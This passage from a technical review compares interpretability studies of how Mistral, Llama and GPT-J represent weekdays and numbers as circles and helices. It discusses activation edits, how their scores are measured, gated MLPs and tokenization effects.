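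Even on the same prompts, the edits differ both in depth and in what they change, since one changes the starting day and the other changes the answer. These two differences are hard to separate because the starting day's token stops mattering once the model has copied the day to the last token, and the last token has no answer to edit before then. Moving the starting day to another day gave the correct new answer about 70% of the time up to layer 14, and never by layer 22. Edits to the last token never worked before layer 18, and worked 83% of the time by layer 31. The best evidence that depth itself matters is that the steps from a single edit at layer 2 become sharper when measured at later layers.

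The steps don't undermine edits that move a point by a whole day, and may even help them work. The days are unevenly spaced, so rotating a day by exactly 51.4° can miss the next day's true position by up to about 8°. If the output hardly changes near each day, an error of that size has little effect.

### How far the result reaches

Gupta and colleagues don't dismiss the circle itself, and they list limits to their argument. They used the same kind of interpolated curve as the May paper, so a different path between Monday and Tuesday might not show the same high sensitivity. Weekday tokens contribute substantially to the sevenfold pattern but don't fully explain it. Researchers don't yet know what causes regions of low sensitivity, or whether these regions reliably mark the activations that real text produces.

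They thank Engels, Michaud and Thomas Fel (a senior author of the May paper) for comments on a draft, but don't say whether any of the three accepts the conclusion.

The most important limit is the choice of weekdays as the concept. There are only seven, and English has few words for anything between them, so they may be unusually likely to form separate states. Gupta and colleagues suggest testing colour, which varies continuously. The gaps can also have a meaning for numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark left some numbers out of their period-100 fit for GPT-J, and those numbers still landed in roughly the right places.

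## How do the results differ between Mistral, Llama and GPT-J?

Researchers have mostly edited dates in Mistral and numbers in GPT-J. They have edited both in Llama, but in two versions, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. None of the studies below ran the same edit on all three model families, so apparent differences between the models may come only from how the experiments were done.

| Study | Edit | Models | Task | Layer | Measure |
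|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engels and colleagues | Overwrite the start with an ideal circle point | Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B | Weekdays, months | All | Old answer's logit minus new answer's |
| Haim and McNamee | Add the difference between two averages | Mistral 7B v0.3, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B | Weekdays, months, clock times | All | New answer's gain on the old one |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | Replace a number with a helix vector | GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B | Addition | All | Rise in the new answer's logit |
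| Levy and Geva | Turn one digit's circle by 180° | Llama 3 8B | Adding zero | 3 | Exact-shift rate |
| Feucht and colleagues | Rotate and enlarge the sum's circles | Llama 3.1 8B | Addition, weekdays, months, hours | 18 | Average output probabilities |
| Gupta and colleagues | Move the day round its ring | Llama 3.1 8B | Sentences, weekday questions | 2 and 28 | Change in the output |

Levy and Geva also read digits from circles in Mistral 7B, but they edited only Llama. Nikankin and colleagues tested Llama 3, Pythia and GPT-J on the same kinds of arithmetic, but they removed neurons instead of changing phases.

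### Why the scores can't be ranked

The helix scored 7.21 in GPT-J and the circle edit scored −2.58 in Mistral, but the two scores are calculated differently. Suppose an edit meant to change the answer from Wednesday to Saturday lowers Wednesday's logit from 15 to 11 and raises Saturday's from 10 to 13. Engels and colleagues would score this as −2, because Saturday now leads by 2. Kantamneni and Tegmark would score it as +3, the rise in Saturday's logit. Haim and McNamee would score it as +7, because Saturday has gone from 5 behind to 2 ahead.

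Scoring every model with the same formula wouldn't be enough to make the results comparable. Kantamneni and Tegmark patched only sums that the model gets right, while Engels and colleagues included the 18 weekday questions that Mistral gets wrong. The right answer's usual lead also differs between models, so a gain of 3 might change the answer in one model and not in another. Dividing each score by the effect of a full-layer patch would help, but the published results for Pythia and Llama are curves without exact values.

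Even an unedited model's accuracy depends on the experiment. For the same starts and offsets, Llama 3.1 8B got 95% of month questions and 86% of weekday questions right in Haim and McNamee's tests, but 82% and 92% in those of Feucht and colleagues. Haim and McNamee compared only the model's scores for valid answers, which can raise accuracy but not lower it. The lower weekday score in their tests must therefore have another cause, most likely the wording of the questions.

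### The helix in Pythia and Llama

Kantamneni and Tegmark repeated their helix experiment on Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. On the same 10,000 sums, GPT-J's accuracy was 80.5%, Pythia's 77.2% and Llama's 98.0%. GPT-J and Pythia were given the same instruction, to output only a number, while Llama's prompt introduced each sum as "a correct addition problem". All three models did worse on larger numbers.

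In both new models, a helix vector could replace the first number in the sum. The helix and the circles without the line also did better than the principal components and the polynomial at most counts of fitted terms. So the result for operands, the numbers being added, holds in all three models Kantamneni and Tegmark tested.

The helix for the sum was a weaker substitute for the real last-token activation in Llama than in GPT-J or Pythia. Kantamneni and Tegmark found this surprising, since the helix for the operand works in Llama. They conclude in the main text that all three models use the Clock algorithm, but they write in an appendix that Llama likely uses a modified procedure. The appendix is safer to rely on, because they studied the individual parts of the circuit only in GPT-J. They suggest that Llama's gated MLPs may explain the difference, but they didn't investigate further.

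### Simple and gated MLPs

GPT-J and Pythia have simple MLPs, whose neurons pass one weighted sum of the incoming activation x through a nonlinear function σ. Neurons in Llama's gated MLPs multiply two weighted sums, after passing one of them through σ:

```
simple neuron:   σ(p·x)
gated neuron:    σ(g·x) × (u·x)
```

Here p, g and u are lists of weights.

The Clock algorithm needs products such as cos(wa)·cos(wb), which a simple neuron can't calculate directly. Llama's function is σ(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which has the property that σ(z) − σ(−z) = z. Two gated neurons with opposite gates could therefore calculate the product exactly:

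σ(cos wa)·cos wb − σ(−cos wa)·cos wb = cos wa·cos wb

So gating should make the Clock easier to build. It might also make other procedures easier, but it is an odd reason to expect Llama to deviate from the Clock.

The 28 addition neurons that Feucht and colleagues later found in Llama 3.1 8B also suggest circular calculation. But on plain addition, the task where the helix for the sum fitted poorly, both numbers feed into both of each neuron's weighted sums, so the numbers aren't separated as neatly as in the equation above. Gating clearly affects how Llama's neurons combine their inputs, but nobody has shown that it causes the poorer fit.

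The fit may be poorer simply because the helix lacks two of the periods Llama uses. Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix has periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, while Feucht and colleagues also found periods of 20 and 50 in Llama's representations of sums. No combination of the helix's nine functions can reproduce a wave with either of those periods, so a fitted vector would leave out part of the sum's representation even if Llama used the Clock. Refitting the helix with the two extra periods would test this. Comparing these three models can't isolate the effect of gating, because Llama is also far more accurate than the other two and has a different tokenizer.

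### Many rules or one calculation?

Kantamneni and Tegmark also cite Nikankin and colleagues, who found neurons in Llama 3 8B that looked unlike those in GPT-J. But Nikankin and colleagues report similar overall results for Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J. If models with both kinds of MLP rely on a "bag of heuristics", gating can't explain why some models use the Clock algorithm and others use heuristics.

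Their most detailed results are for Llama 3 8B. They patched neurons one at a time and found that about 200 per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the model's behaviour on arithmetic. For each of the four basic operations, they took the top 200 neurons in each of 16 layers and compared them with simple rules, such as "the first number is even" or "the result lies in this range". A neuron matched a rule if the prompts on which it contributed most to the right answer overlapped by more than 60% with the prompts the rule covers. For each operation, 91% of the 3,200 neurons matched at least one rule.

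Nikankin and colleagues then removed all the neurons for one rule at a time. On prompts covered by the rule, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and it usually fell less on other prompts. The rules therefore help to predict which neurons matter for which sums, but each neuron may still be part of a larger calculation. The researchers chose the rules by looking at the neurons, and they acknowledge that human expectations may have influenced the list.

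The two models' neurons may look different partly because the researchers measured them at different points. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted waves to neurons' weighted sums before the nonlinear function, while Nikankin and colleagues classified neurons by their activity after it. The function pushes most negative values close to zero, so a neuron whose weighted sum is a smooth wave with a period of 10 can end up active only for certain last digits, which looks much more like an on-off rule. In a gated neuron, multiplying by another wave can narrow the pattern further.

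The two accounts may also describe different stages of the computation. In Llama 3.1 8B, the 28 addition neurons form the sum at layer 18. Most of the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues classified in Llama 3 8B come from later layers. Their example of a neuron for results between 150 and 180 is in layer 24. Many of these neurons could be converting a finished sum into scores for particular answers. Nikankin and colleagues, however, argue that Fourier features are only part of the mechanism. Researchers could test between these views by writing a different sum onto the circles at layer 18 and checking whether the later neurons respond to the new sum or to the original numbers.

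### One calendar experiment on three models

The study by Haim and McNamee is the closest thing to a common test of date edits, although its edit isn't a rotation and it doesn't include GPT-J. Without any edit, the models answered this share of questions correctly:

| Model | Weekdays | Months | Clock times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 95% | 95% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 59% | 85% | 80% |
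| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77% | 70% | 76% |

Llama and Mistral are better at months than weekdays, while Qwen is better at weekdays. The weekday gap between Llama 3.1 and the older Llama 3 8B is as large as the gap between Llama 3.1 and Mistral. Engels and colleagues measured 59% for Llama 3 8B, using almost the same wording and the same way of choosing an answer. This difference between Llama versions is a good reason not to assume that the addition mechanism in Llama 3.1 also explains the circle edits in Llama 3.

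The effect of depth is much more consistent across the models than accuracy is. In all three, the last token becomes the better place to edit about two-thirds of the way through. Haim and McNamee located this switch by finding where the curves crossed, and their estimates for the three tasks agreed to within 2.5% of a model's depth, which is less than one layer in a 32-layer model. Mistral gets many more weekday questions wrong than Llama, but it follows the same broad sequence.

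Haim and McNamee also edited the direction of an activation separately from its length. For example, they gave January's activation the average direction of February's activations but kept its original length. On the last token, changing only the direction in late layers was enough to shift the answer, while changing only the length had almost no effect. On the tokens for the start and the offset, neither edit had much effect at any layer.

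The direction edit's failure in early layers is puzzling, because giving January's activation February's average direction should be almost the same as replacing the whole activation, which works well in the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Haim and McNamee had predicted the failure, but they don't reconcile it with that replacement's success. The edit also changed the direction of the entire activation rather than a month's angle on its circle, so its failure doesn't rule out that early layers use the circle.

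### The same periods in different models

Models can represent numbers in similar ways and still calculate with them differently. *Convergent Evolution* examines number embeddings, the vectors that models assign to number tokens before the first layer. Strong components with periods of 2, 5 and 10 appear in GPT-2, Llama 3, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3, as well as in Mamba, which isn't a transformer, and in GloVe and FastText, two older methods for turning words into vectors. Even a count of how often each number occurs in the training text has these periods, and counting occurrences involves no arithmetic on the numbers themselves, so shared periods are weak evidence of a shared algorithm.

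To prove that a probe can fail despite a strong component, the paper uses an example that places each number n on a line at

e(n) = A·(n mod T) + B·⌊n/T⌋

where ⌊n/T⌋ is n divided by T and rounded down. For T = 10, A spreads out the last digits and B spreads out the tens. If B is small, 7, 17 and 27 lie close together, and a linear probe can pick out the numbers ending in 7. If B is large, these numbers are far apart, with other numbers between them, and the probe does little better than chance. The strength of the period-10 component is the same in both cases because it depends only on A.

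This also happens in trained networks. When trained on the same text, an LSTM, an older kind of network, developed a stronger period-10 component than a transformer. But a linear probe for the last digit scored close to 0 for the LSTM and 85 for the transformer, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

The next table uses the same scale for three fully trained language models. Each column shows how well a linear probe could read the remainder after division by the column's number.

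| Model | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 99.4 | −3.5 | 98.5 | −9.4 | 99.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | −10.2 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 99.8 | 84.4 | 99.9 |

The results for Mistral, Llama and GPT-J mostly overlap. All three models represent the remainders that come naturally from writing numbers in base ten, but they differ on remainders after division by 3 and 7.

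*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) found even closer agreement among eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. The 63 strongest frequencies in the number embeddings were the same in every model. The researchers chose 63 because it was the largest count with perfect agreement, so the figure is a best case. Still, the models agreed much less on other tokens they share.

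The researchers also tested the calendar circles in six models by fitting a wave-based probe to all but one of the days or months and using it to identify the missing one. In every model, the probe identified 6 of the 7 days and 11 of the 12 months, missing only Monday and January, the first item in each list. When they reversed the lists, it missed Sunday and December instead, so the mistake comes from the probe. Identifying a missing day this way is better evidence of calendar order than fitting a circle to all seven days at once.

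In a separate experiment on three models, Štefánik and colleagues took multiplication and division problems that a model had got wrong and moved its activations towards a vector that their probe decoded as the right answer. This corrected up to 30% of the multiplication errors and up to 42% of the division errors, using the best layers and the best strength for each edit. The results show that later layers can use this kind of representation, but not that the models calculate their answers by the same steps.

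Neither of these papers tested Mistral or GPT-J. But the periods of 2, 5 and 10 in GPT-J and the digit circles in Mistral fit the same pattern, so all three model families probably share at least some base-ten structure.

### Numbers in one token or several

Some comparisons between models require redesigning the edit, because the models split numbers into tokens differently. GPT-J has single tokens for whole numbers up to 361, Pythia up to 557 and Llama 3.1 up to 999. Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B split numbers into digits. In "37 + 25 =", GPT-J has one activation for 37, which a researcher can replace with the helix vector for 43. Mistral has one activation for "3" and another for "7". The activation on "7" also carries information about the "3", but replacing only that activation leaves the one on "3" unchanged, and later layers can still use it.

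Splitting the answer into digits causes a similar problem. GPT-J can output "62" as one token, so Kantamneni and Tegmark can measure that token's logit. Mistral outputs one digit at a time, so it has no single logit for the complete answer. It also has to account for the carry from 7 + 5 before it can output the correct first digit, "6".

Some of the necessary information collects on a number's last token. In a Llama model with about a billion parameters, Štefánik and colleagues used the last token of a long number to recover the piece just before it with 99% accuracy. Accuracy dropped quickly for pieces further back. So editing only the last digit's token might work for short numbers in Mistral, if the researcher also stopped later layers from using the earlier digits' tokens.

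Tokenization can also change what a model learns. *Convergent Evolution* describes transformers trained from scratch on addition with numbers of up to nine digits, split into blocks of three. Each block of the answer is

c = (a + b + carry) mod 1000

so the model has to learn modular addition even though the task is ordinary addition. Two different training methods both produced clear periods of 2, 5 and 10. When every number fitted into one token, the periods varied from run to run, and probes for these remainders stayed near chance.

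Those transformers were trained only on sums. GPT-J, which was trained on ordinary text, has the base-ten periods even though it represents each small number as one token. But a model that splits numbers into digits has to solve a remainder problem at every digit, and it could learn a different procedure from GPT-J's and still have a circle for the last digit. Nikankin and colleagues likewise warn that their conclusions might not apply to models that process numbers one digit at a time.

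Weekdays largely avoid the problem because each name is a single token in both Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Running the weekday circle edit on GPT-J may therefore be the easiest way to fill the gap in the comparison, if the model can answer enough of the questions, which GPT-2 cannot.
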